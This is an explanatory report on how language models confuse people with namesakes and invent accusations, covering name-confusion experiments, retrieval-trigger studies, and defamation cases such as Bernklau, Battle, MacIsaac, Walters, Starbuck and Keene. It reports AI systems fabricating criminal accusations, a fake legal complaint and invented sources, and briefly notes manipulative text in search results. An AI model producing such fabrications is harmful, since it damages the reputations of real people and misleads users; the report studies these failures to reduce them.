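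They first asked three models whether they knew of a specific real person with exactly the given name.

| Model | Recognised the celebrity | Claimed to know the unrelated invented name | Connected the misspelt name with the celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 5.1% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 19.9% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 14.5% | 79.2% |

The figures in the last column show that models detect the resemblance between names, which is a precondition for confusing two people, but they don't measure the confusion itself. Under the prompt's instructions, a model that couldn't identify a name was supposed to give any similar name it could identify, so naming the celebrity was a good answer. Some of the claims in the middle column may also be correct, because an invented name can belong to a real but little-known person.

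Next, in a better test of confusion, the models read short texts about ordinary people and had to label each person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender using only the text. Each set used identical texts for the celebrity's name and the comparison names, so any difference in the labels must come from the name.

Some texts gave a person with a celebrity's name different details, such as being a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, and no model replaced these with the celebrity's. Other texts mentioned only a hobby or two, so the correct label was "cannot determine". Claude and Gemini never filled in the celebrity's occupation, age or country for these texts. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0% of the time, age bracket 14.9% and country 6.8%. For example, it labelled a Sheryl Crow who likes long walks and grows vegetables as an entertainer. It filled in the celebrity's details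 about 1% of the time when the name was misspelt, and never when the person shared only a first name or surname with the celebrity.

Guessing that a text about a Sheryl Crow concerns the singer breaks the instructions and is wrong about anyone else with that name, though the guess isn't absurd. Small changes to the instructions had large effects. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate for occupations rose to 29.3% when Wang and Song promised a bonus for every specific label, and fell to zero when they added a sentence warning that the person might only share a celebrity's name.

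Sharing a celebrity's name can also affect how a model judges a person. When Gemini rated job applicants' suitability for leadership from notes that mentioned only their hobbies, applicants with a celebrity's name scored 0.28 points higher on a ten-point scale than applicants with ordinary names, who averaged 1.08.

This is good evidence that current models rarely transfer a famous person's details to someone with a similar name when they are given a text and clear instructions to use only that text. People who ask a chatbot about an unknown person usually provide neither. A model may also reasonably treat a slightly different name as a typo, since most people who type a celebrity's name with one wrong letter mean the celebrity. The study doesn't test how often this assumption causes errors on questions asked without a text, or what happens when both people are obscure.

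### The reporter and the defendants

Martin Bernklau spent years covering criminal trials for German newspapers. When he entered his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, it described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows. The descriptions came from cases he had reported on. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the chatbot also gave his address and telephone number.

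In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), the computer scientist Simon Thorne suggests that Bernklau's articles were in the training data, where his name appeared repeatedly beside words about abuse and fraud. German newspapers often withhold defendants' full names, so his byline may have been the only full name in many of these articles. A model that learned this association but not his role could easily attribute the crimes to him, even though no namesake was involved.

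This explanation fits the evidence that models give wrong answers more confidently when those answers appear alongside the subject in many texts. But nobody outside Microsoft could inspect Copilot, which can also search the web, so the articles may have reached it as search results, though the mistake would be the same. Lawyers, judges and expert witnesses could face the same problem, because their names also appear mostly in texts about other people's wrongdoing.

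Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, which the authorities rejected because they could not identify a real person who had made the statements. After a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared, but heise online reports that they returned a few days later. By September 2024 Microsoft had added a prewritten reply that explains the error and clears him, but this does not protect other court reporters from the same error. Thorne thinks a permanent fix would require removing Bernklau's name from his articles, which would also remove the evidence that he wrote them.

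### Search results about two people

Microsoft's search engine Bing combined the biographies of two men with nearly identical names in one short summary, according to the research project Knowing Machines. Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran who teaches about aerospace. Jeffrey Leon Battle belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group that tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The summary began with the educator and continued with the other man's eighteen-year sentence for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States.

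Bing had sources for this summary. According to the complaint, as quoted by the law firm BCLP, a note below the text attributed it to AI and "multiple online sources", and the summary linked to the convicted man's Wikipedia page. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, uses the case as an example of a system combining true facts into a false statement.

The combination can happen in a few steps. Software searches the web for a name and selects passages that match it. It then puts the passages together with the user's request, and the model writes a summary. Suppose a search for Maren Oldquist returns these two passages:

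- A publisher's page: "Maren Oldquist has translated nine Portuguese novels."
- A local newspaper: "Oldquist, 61, received a suspended sentence for fraud."

If the model assumes that both passages are about the same woman, it may write that the translator Maren Oldquist received a suspended sentence for fraud. A program that checks each claim against the sources will approve the summary, because one page supports the translations and the other supports the fraud sentence. To catch the error, the program would have to check whether the two pages describe the same person.

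Searching for aliases as well can make this worse, because it can bring in many passages about other entities, as Gottesman and colleagues found. A model's tendency to follow its sources can also lead to false claims about the person. Wang and Song's models stopped using what they had learned about a celebrity as soon as a text contradicted it. That is desirable when the text is about the right person, but a model that treats a page about a namesake the same way will attribute the namesake's crimes to the person in question. Each of Wang and Song's texts described only one person, so the experiment doesn't show how well models detect that two pages are about different people.

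Models make such errors about well-known people too. Ashley MacIsaac is a prize-winning Canadian fiddler with a long public career. In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled his concert after finding a Google AI Overview (the summary that often appears above search results) about him. According to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, he alleges that the summary attributed several convictions to him, including sexual assault and internet luring involving a child, and described him as being on the national sex offender registry.

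MacIsaac said the information came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. Godin's report in the local newspaper, *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*, also traces it to someone from Newfoundland, whereas MacIsaac is from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia. Google did not confirm the source. Its spokesperson told Global News that when its features "misinterpret web content", the company uses those cases to improve its systems. The First Nation apologised publicly.

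Neither lawsuit has produced a public finding on what went wrong. Battle sued Microsoft in July 2023 for $25 million, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. In October 2024 a federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration and put the case on hold, and BCLP doubts that the public will ever learn the result. MacIsaac sued Google in February 2026 for 1.5 million Canadian dollars, but he dropped the case on 29 July without giving a reason in the court notice. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that no court had tested his claims.

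A summarising system could guard against such mergers by sorting the pages by person before writing. It would combine two pages only if they agreed on details such as age, home town and profession, not just a surname. In MacIsaac's case, the mismatch between Newfoundland and Cape Breton should have raised a doubt. Pages about obscure people often lack such details, and the safest course is then to leave out the accusation or say that it may concern somebody else.

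The Battle and MacIsaac cases show that a system with search can still mistake one person for another, but three complaints that reached the press are not enough to estimate an error rate. Researchers could estimate one by collecting pairs of real namesakes, sorting the pages about them by hand, and counting how often a system's summary of one person includes facts about the other.

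## When should a model have to look a person up?

A model with retrieval doesn't need to have memorized a fact, because it can take the answer from documents that software finds and adds to the prompt. A single obituary is enough if the search finds it. But searching takes time and money, and a misleading page can spoil an answer the model would otherwise have got right.

### From remembering to reading

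Suppose somebody asks where Maren Oldquist was born. A program called a retriever ranks stored passages by how well they match the question, and her obituary ranks first. The software puts the obituary above the question in the prompt, so the model only has to copy "Svendborg".

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues found that GPT-Neo models no longer did worse on questions about rare facts when they were given the paragraph containing the answer. They also tried a real retriever, BM25, which scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives unusual words more weight. With three paragraphs from BM25, the models did better than they had without retrieved text at every level of frequency, and they improved most on rare facts. But BM25 was somewhat less likely to find the answer when the fact was rare, so frequency still mattered a little.

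*When Not to Trust Language Models* found that retrieval could make up for a large difference in model size. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects in PopQA, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, given one retrieved paragraph, did better than GPT-3 answering from memory. The paragraph came from Contriever, a retriever that compares meanings. BM25, which matches words, worked better for the least popular subjects, perhaps because an unusual name is easy to find by its spelling.

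Retrieval also did some harm. The table shows how GPT-3 did on PopQA with and without a paragraph from Contriever.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Giving GPT-3 a retrieved paragraph corrected 17% of its answers and spoiled 10%, a net gain of seven points. The paragraph contained the right answer for 42% of all questions but only 14% of those where it spoiled GPT-3's answer, so bad search results probably caused the errors. The spoiled answers were concentrated among popular subjects, which GPT-3 already knew about. A system that always chose the better of the answers with and without the paragraph would have got 51% right.

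### Searching only for less popular subjects

The same researchers tried to get closer to that figure with a method they called Adaptive Retrieval, which decides whether to search from the question alone:

1. For each relation, such as a film's director, take a set of questions with known answers and have the model answer each one with and without a retrieved paragraph.
2. Try different thresholds for the subject's Wikipedia page views. Below the threshold, use the answer with the paragraph, and above it, use the answer from memory. Keep the threshold that gives the most correct answers.
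3. For a new question, look up the subject's page views and search only if they are below the threshold for that relation.

Each type of fact needs its own threshold for requiring a lookup, because models can often guess the country of an obscure place but not the director of an obscure film.

The paper's introduction reports an improvement of up to 10% on PopQA. In its detailed results, the best combination got 46.5% right, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. Adaptive Retrieval also cut the fees for using GPT-3 by about half, because prompts without a retrieved paragraph are shorter. On another set of questions, with few popular subjects, it saved only 15%. Small models gained little because they had to search for almost everything.

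PopQA identifies each subject by its database entry, but a chatbot's users don't. If the software takes "Oldquist" to mean Karin, the swimmer, it will find plenty of page views and skip the search, even if the question was about Maren. The software therefore has to identify the person before it can apply a popularity rule.

### What should trigger a search?

A model's uncertainty is a more direct guide to what it can recall than a person's popularity, which is only a rough one. The system can have the model draft an answer, measure how spread out its probabilities were or how much several drafts disagree, and search if the spread or disagreement is too high.

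Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 ways of deciding when to search, 27 of them simple measures of uncertainty. Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, added popularity and other features that are available without running the model. Both used Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of several public sets. These are the results for two of the sets, with a measure of disagreement between drafts as the example of an uncertainty trigger:

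| When the system searches | TriviaQA: correct | Searches per question | Natural Questions: correct | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 63.6% | 0 | 44.6% | 0 |
| Always | 61.0% | 1 | 49.6% | 1 |
| When popularity is low | 63.2% | 0.15 | 49.8% | 0.92 |
| When the model is uncertain | 64.0% | 0.26 | 51.2% | 0.81 |
| Only when it helps (known afterwards) | 73.6% | 0.36 | 60.8% | 0.55 |

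With 500 questions, differences of a point or two may be chance, so the table doesn't establish that uncertainty is a better trigger than popularity. Both triggers score far below the last row, which is an upper limit because it uses the correct answers. On TriviaQA, searching every time was slightly worse than never searching.

Popularity takes less computation to use, because the system can store page views in advance and run the model only once. The uncertainty trigger requires another run whenever the system searches, for an average of about 1.3 runs per TriviaQA question. More elaborate methods take much more computation without a clear benefit. Rowen, one of the methods Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested, got 65.6% of TriviaQA questions right, with about 29 model runs and seven searches per question. A simple measure based on the model's probabilities reached 65.0% with 1.2 runs and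 0.22 searches.

Yona and colleagues argue that a model's awareness of its own uncertainty matters more when it can search. The model needs it to decide when to search and how far to trust a page that contradicts what it has learned. But a model that searches only when it is uncertain will miss errors it makes consistently, such as answering "Copenhagen" every time somebody asks about Maren.

A system could also use the entity recognition signal to decide whether to look a person up. This signal is the model's internal sign that a name is familiar, and it is available before the model writes anything. But Maren's name may be familiar even if the model hasn't stored her birthplace.

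All three triggers estimate how likely the model is to be wrong, but not how much harm a wrong answer would do. That harm depends on what the reply claims about the person, which often can't be predicted from the question. Martin Bernklau, for example, entered only his name and location. A trigger based on harm would therefore have to check the draft reply and require a source for any accusation in it, however confident the model was. None of the studies described here tests such a trigger.

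### Assistants that decide for themselves

Many current assistants have a search tool and choose when to use it. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested seven models on 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations, 238 of which had no Wikipedia page. They asked each model for a paragraph about each one. GPT-4o then split the paragraph into separate claims and checked them on the web, and the score is the share of claims it judged correct. These are the average scores for four of the models:

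| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Best choice, known afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (searched for 0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

The models differed widely in how often they searched. Mistral never searched, although searching would have helped it a great deal, while Gemma searched for nearly everything. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but apparently for the wrong names, because searching did not improve its score. Search results could mislead even the larger open models. When GPT-OSS had done well from memory, searching lowered its score in 32% of cases.

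The last column overstates what a better trigger could achieve. It shows the higher of two scores for each name, so random variation between replies also raises it.

The scoring has two weaknesses that matter for obscure people. A refusal scores zero, the same as an entirely false paragraph, so the test can't show whether a model was right to decline. Some prompts are also little more than an ambiguous name, such as "Damodaran". Because the judge checks each claim separately, a model could score well by describing a different Damodaran from the one the original user meant. Wu and colleagues removed personally identifying information from the conversations, so the test probably includes few private people.

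They then trained a small classifier for each of the six open models to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether its answer from memory would be good enough. When the classifier was used to decide when GPT-OSS should search, the model searched for 72% of the names and scored 0.76, the same as when it always searched. The classifier also seemed to select names better when searches were limited. When Gemma could search for only 40% of the names, it scored 0.71 with the classifier and 0.67 without it. That comparison favors the classifier, because it ranked all the names by need, while the alternative used up the searches on the first names for which Gemma requested a search.

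A similar classifier was much worse at predicting whether a search would help. This makes sense because the benefit depends on what the search finds as well as on what the model lacks. For example, a model may be able to detect that it lacks a retired postmaster's birthplace, but this doesn't indicate whether any website lists it.

Developers can also train a model to decide whether to search. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, first trained small models to answer questions both with and without a search tool. They then had each model answer every training question several times from memory. If at least half of the answers were right, they labelled the question as needing no search. They then trained the model to predict these labels.

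On PopQA, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters answered 42.8% of questions correctly with this method, compared with 43.9% for a version that always searched and 17.3% for one that never did. Across seven question sets, the method made 34–38% fewer searches than the version that always searched and lost about two points of accuracy. Simply deducting a little from the reward for each search worked less well, because the models learned to avoid searching even when they needed to.

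These savings came with many errors. When the Qwen model decided not to search, only 45% of its answers were correct, and the figure for a Llama model of similar size was 53%. The scoring accepted only exact matches and many questions were hard, but a model that is wrong about half the time when it relies on memory should not decide by itself whether an accusation needs a source.

### Why not search every time?

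A rule that requires a search for every question about a person would be simple to state and check, but it would slow down many answers that the model could get right without one. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that adding a retrieved passage nearly doubled the time the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J took to answer.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens nine models used per correct reply on 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer. They counted each token a model wrote as one, each token it read as a quarter and each search as 500. When a question had no answer, they counted an abstention as correct.

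| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right, on questions with an answer | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstained, on questions without one | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Cost per correct reply, in tokens | 382 | 765 |

Search doubled the cost and gave more right answers, but it also made the models more likely to answer questions they should have declined. They did worst on questions that left out necessary information, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. They abstained on 28% of these without search and only 22% with it. A question about an obscure person with a famous namesake is similarly ambiguous, so models may also do badly on those, although the study didn't test people's names specifically.

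When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisier collection of web text, the models kept searching, which raised the average cost per correct reply to about 3.6 times as much. Search results can also contain text designed to manipulate a model, and Lin and colleagues point out that a query can leak sensitive information to whoever runs the search engine. Such a leak is especially serious when the question concerns a private person.

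### Weighing a search against an error

Whether a search is worthwhile depends on the chance of an error and on how much harm the error would do. Let *m* be the chance that an answer from memory is wrong, *s* the chance that an answer after a search is wrong, *H* the harm of a wrong answer, *c* the cost of a search and *d* the cost of declining to answer. The expected losses are

- from memory: *mH*
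- after a search: *c* + *sH*
- declining: *d*

and the system should choose the smallest. A search is better than memory when (*m* − *s*)*H* > *c*, which means that the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost.

The following numbers are made up, and the cost of one search is the unit for all costs and harms.

| | Celebrity's birthplace | Maren Oldquist's birthplace | Crime by a private person |
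|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error from memory (*m*) | 1% | 70% | 50% |
| Chance of error after a search (*s*) | 0.5% | 10% | 5% |
| Harm of an error (*H*) | 20 | 20 | 100,000 |
| Cost of declining (*d*) | 5 | 5 | 500 |
| **Expected loss from memory** | **0.2** | 14 | 50,000 |
| **Expected loss after a search** | 1.1 | **3** | 5,001 |
| **Expected loss from declining** | 5 | 5 | **500** |

The model doesn't need to search for the celebrity's birthplace, because it will almost certainly get it right and little depends on the answer. A mistake about Maren's birthplace would do equally little harm, but the model is so likely to make one that a search is worthwhile.

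For the accusation, a search reduces the expected loss to a tenth, but declining to answer reduces it to a tenth of that. The 5% error rate that remains after a search is far too high when somebody may lose their job over each error. Searching and then always answering would be better than declining only if that rate were below about 0.5%.

The system can do better by searching and then declining unless it finds strong evidence. Suppose it repeats an accusation only if a reliable source clearly concerns the same person, that this happens in a fifth of cases, and that one in a thousand of those accusations is still false. The expected loss is then

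1 + 0.2 × 0.001 × 100,000 + 0.8 × 500 = 421

which is less than the 500 for declining outright. Most of what remains is the inconvenience of declining in the other four fifths of cases.

Nobody can measure the harm to a stranger's reputation this precisely, and a system has only rough estimates of its own error rates. But the options for the accusation would rank in the same order even if *H* were 20,000 instead of 100,000. The developer pays for the search and the user waits for it, while the person described suffers most of the harm. A developer that considered only its own costs and its users' convenience would therefore search too rarely.

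### What a retrieval requirement would have to include

A model could be required to search before making two kinds of claim: any specific claim about a person it is unlikely to have reliable facts about, and any seriously damaging claim about anybody. For ordinary facts, the the decision to search could depend on how well known the person is or how uncertain the model is. The model should search before making an accusation regardless of either.

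After the search, the system would also have to check that the pages concern the same person, and that this is the person the user means. If it can't tell, it should ask which Oldquist the user has in mind. None of the studies above measures how well models do this. Their questions mostly have one intended subject, and scoring answers for correctness does little to detect true statements about the wrong person.

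The system should also cite a source for each claim so that a reader can check it. A list of links under the whole reply is less useful. For an accusation, the citation would need to support the claim and show that it is about the right person, and the link in Bing's summary of the two Battles did not do both.

Finally, the system has to decline when it finds nothing suitable, and models with search do this badly. Xie and colleagues sorted the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. When all the documents seemed to support an answer, the models abstained only 16–20% of the time, compared with 89–99% when all of them indicated there was none. Only 13–22% of the retrieved documents indicated that a question had no answer. People write down what they know, so hardly any web pages mention that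 a person's birthplace is unrecorded.

When six models with search were told that they could abstain, their average abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 50% to 60%, while their accuracy on the other questions fell only from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of good abstentions to the prompt raised the abstention rate to 63%. But the models still answered more than a third of the questions they should have declined, so an instruction is too weak a safeguard against false accusations. Before the user sees the reply, a separate program could delete any accusation that lacks a source about the right person.

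## Who is liable when a model defames someone?

When a chatbot tells users a false accusation about someone, that person may be able to sue the company that runs it for defamation. Courts have only begun to apply defamation law to language models. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who tracks the lawsuits in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, had counted nine such claims in US courts by July 2026.

Suppose a chatbot replies that Maren Oldquist received a suspended sentence for fraud. To win in a US court, she would generally have to show five things:

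- The statement is false, damages her reputation, and reads as a statement of fact. An opinion, such as that her translations are dull, doesn't count.
- It is about her. A reader must be able to tell that it means her and not another Oldquist.
- The company communicated it to somebody other than her. Lawyers call this publication, although one reader is enough.
- The company was at fault.
- The statement harmed her.

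States differ on what harm a plaintiff must prove. Judge Adams (2026) explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that Delaware doesn't require proof of specific losses for certain kinds of accusation. Tennessee never presumes harm, but it accepts humiliation or emotional distress as evidence of it.

### Why public figures have to prove more

A private person usually has to prove only negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable one would have. Under the standard from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The defendant need not have acted out of spite. At trial, the plaintiff must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must prove that the particular people responsible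 for the publication had this state of mind.

The rule lets people discuss public affairs without fear that an honest mistake will ruin them. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court added that public figures can usually reach an audience to answer a falsehood, and that most chose public life. A retired postmaster made no such choice, and few people would hear his reply.

The easier standard therefore applies to the people about whom models have the least information. But the plaintiffs in the three cases below all count as public figures, at least for now, so we can learn little from their cases about how a private person would fare.

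### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 a journalist named Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. The complaint was from a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington State. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. After further requests, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money.

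Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, which had nothing to do with missing money. By his account, reported in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, Riehl then asked ChatGPT for a passage from the complaint and afterward for the whole document, and it made up both, giving the full document a wrong case number. Walters was a media spokesman for the foundation, and the model may have used his name because its training text linked him to the foundation.

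Riehl sat on the foundation's board and found the claim suspicious. He confirmed within about an hour and a half that it was false, and he never published it, as the ABA Journal reports. If he had, Walters could have sued him as well, because a person who repeats a defamatory statement can be liable for it.

Walters sued only OpenAI. On 19 May 2025, Judge Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for the company without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her order at length. She gave three grounds, each of which was enough to end the case.

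The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, and he had seen OpenAI's general warnings about errors. According to a commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, ChatGPT's replies to him also included more specific warnings that it could not access the internet or the link, and that it had no information about the period when the foundation filed its complaint.

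The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make false statements. Cason replied that a publisher isn't negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake", since a developer would then be liable for every error, however much care it took. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. An expert for OpenAI testified that its efforts to prevent errors led the industry, and Walters called no one to contradict him. Cason also found that Walters, who put his audience at 1.2 million per quarter-hour, was a public figure and had not shown actual malice.

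The third ground was that Walters had suffered no harm, which he conceded. He couldn't get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

A plaintiff with no loss, no expert and no reader who believed the statement would probably have lost against a newspaper too. Goldman's blog therefore draws only limited lessons from the case. It also notes that judging OpenAI by industry practice is a problem because a company of that size largely sets that practice.

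### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. He alleges that Google's AI products made 22 false statements about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including that he had been accused of raping a minor, had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and had pleaded guilty after shooting somebody in the leg. Some mentioned an ex-wife who does not exist. He also alleges that the products invented sources for the statements. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

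Google asked the court to dismiss the case, and on 24 July 2026 Adams refused. At this stage in Delaware, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether he could possibly win. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Google defamed anybody.

The main dispute was over actual malice. Starbuck says he warned Google repeatedly. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024 about Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. He also exchanged emails with an employee who, he says, tried to help and then resigned. His letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025 reached Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared. He argues that if Google knew of the false claims and let them continue, it either knew they were false or did not care.

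Google argued that Starbuck had not said what the letters contained, that lawyers are not responsible for a model's output, and that he had not explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams thought the letters might have listed the same false claims, and that the right people might have seen them and done nothing. She left the facts to discovery, when each side must give the other its evidence. She added that courts have accepted fabrication as evidence of actual malice.

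Starbuck also relies on "admissions" by the chatbot. He says it reported giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and having a deliberate bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams did not rule out that these admissions were accurate. They are very weak evidence, because a language model has no record of its conversations with other users unless software supplies one, and it might well fabricate a precise number in answer to a leading question. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) calls such admissions red herrings, but accepts that continuing after a warning may show actual malice.

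ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports that Google has publicly said most of the allegations concern errors by Bard that it dealt with in 2023, and that a creative user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading. The 22 statements all date from 2025, so the reply about Bard doesn't fit them. The point about prompting could matter more, because Starbuck will have trouble proving publication if he or his supporters drew out the statements on purpose and no one else received them.

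### Keene v. Google

James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is the subject of the television series *Black Bird*, in which he befriends a suspected serial killer in prison to get a confession. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole, and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. One summary cited Wikipedia, although Keene says the article contained no such claim. If his allegations are true, the model may have attributed the suspected killer's story to him.

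Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report from a blog that follows AI lawsuits, describes a September 2026 ruling, after which Keene amended the suit. Federal judge Thomas Durkin in Chicago let part of the case go ahead. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice. Google argued that a notice under its summaries warns of mistakes, but whether the notice appeared was in dispute, so he did not decide the case on that basis.

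Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. He says he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again that summer, and that the company apologised privately for an "unknown error". He also alleges that an AI Overview on 15 June 2026 again stated that he was serving life without parole, this time in Butner, North Carolina, and that others called him a "drug/gun dealer" in July and a former drug "kingpin" in September. Keene has a drug conviction but denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin.

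The life sentence is probably his best evidence, because he says it reappeared a year after he reported it. "Kingpin" is weaker, since US courts generally don't treat a statement as false if its substance is true and only the details are exaggerated. The amended complaint also gives the minimum claim as $2.5 million in one place and what appears to be $250 million in another.

### Does a warning protect the company?

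In a January 2026 brief in Keene's case, Google argued that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact, given the disclaimers that come with them (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). This is a serious argument, because defamation law protects people from statements that readers might believe, and a company that tells every user to check the output has been honest about what it is selling. Without some protection of this kind, the company might have to withdraw a useful and mostly accurate product.

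In one of the posts on Reason's list, Volokh counters that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk that it is wrong. A newspaper doesn't escape liability by calling an accusation a rumour. Readers also act on AI output despite the warnings, as the First Nation that cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert did.

The same notice appears under a correct answer about the capital of France and under an invented conviction, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart. The specific warnings in Walters's case were much more informative because they concerned the document Riehl had asked about. Riehl could also check the output against what he knew of the foundation. Someone who asks a chatbot about a job applicant they don't know has nothing to compare the answer with, so a court could follow Walters closely and still reach a different result in that situation.

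### Can a company be at fault for one reply among billions?

Actual malice depends on what somebody knew about a particular statement, but no employee writes a chatbot's replies or reads them before the user does. A company can know that its model gets a certain share of answers wrong without knowing that a particular answer is wrong. On this view, a company that works hard to reduce errors has done all the law can require, and nobody is at fault for a false statement the model still produces.

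Plaintiffs can respond by challenging the system's design instead of the single reply. Under a negligence test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is smaller than the harm it would be expected to prevent. This is nearly the same as weighing the burden of a search against the harm of an error. A plaintiff could argue that requiring a source for every accusation is a small burden compared with the damage a false accusation does.

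Cason used a different test, based on what publishers with the normal skill of their profession do. Even under that test, a plaintiff today could offer evidence that Walters did not offer. Some leading models now decline far more often than others when they lack the answer, which makes it harder to argue that false statements are unavoidable. But the figures on this cover professional and academic knowledge, and a court would want figures on accusations against people.

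Once a company has been warned that its model falsely called a named man a murderer, it can't plausibly claim ignorance if the model repeats the accusation. But correcting that error may not prevent the next one. A model that lacks facts about somebody can invent a shooting today and a nanny's complaint tomorrow, and a letter about the first doesn't notify the company of the second. The company could block all accusations about that person or write a fixed reply, as Microsoft did for Martin Bernklau. Such a block might also hide true accusations, which is a real drawback if the person is a politician but a small one if they are a private citizen with no criminal record.

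### Immunity for platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This is why people usually can't sue a social network over a user's post. A company could argue that a model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to a question the user chose, and that a summary of web pages is similar to the extracts under an ordinary search result.

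Volokh and Bambauer (2026) say in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect content an AI generates. This seems right for fabrication, because nobody else provided the false part. The argument for immunity is stronger when a summary accurately repeats a defamatory page. Identity confusion falls in between. In the summary that merged two men named Battle, other people wrote every fact, but only the system combined them.

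The main rulings so far have not settled whether immunity applies. Judge Cason ruled for OpenAI on other grounds, and Google based its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case on publication, actual malice and damages, not immunity.

### An injunction in Munich

A German court has gone further than any of these American ones. Users who searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, got an AI Overview that began by confirming the suspicion and described subscription traps and poor customer service. As *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* explains, the system had confused the publishers with other companies. Early in 2026, the publishers formally demanded that Google stop, but it did not correct the summary, according to ASIS International (2026).

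Search engines normally have some protection in such cases because their results lead to pages they do not control. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. The summary contained statements that appeared in none of the linked pages, so the publishers had no other website to sue, and only Google could correct the summary. The court ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine.

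The order is a preliminary injunction that Google can appeal, and it covers only these claims about these companies, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. It also does less than an award of damages would, since a German court can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding anyone at fault. The court therefore did not have to decide whether Google was at fault, which is the main question in the American cases.

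### What rarity does to a claim

A model may be far more likely to make a false statement about an obscure person than about a celebrity, but far fewer people will ask. With made-up numbers for a year of questions, the two effects might combine like this:

| | Celebrity | Maren Oldquist |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Chance that a reply contains a false accusation | 0.01% | 5% |
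| Expected number of people who receive one | 100 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody receives one | almost 0 | 36% |

(The last figure for Maren is 0.95²⁰, which assumes that each reply is independent of the others.)

The only person who reads the chatbot's statement about Maren could be an employer who rejects her without saying why. She would then have suffered a serious loss without knowing there was anything to sue over or ask the company to correct. If she becomes suspicious and asks the chatbot herself, its reply to her does not count as publication. At best, it suggests that others received something similar. That evidence is fairly good if the system keeps confusing her with the same convicted Oldquist, and poor if it invents something different each time.

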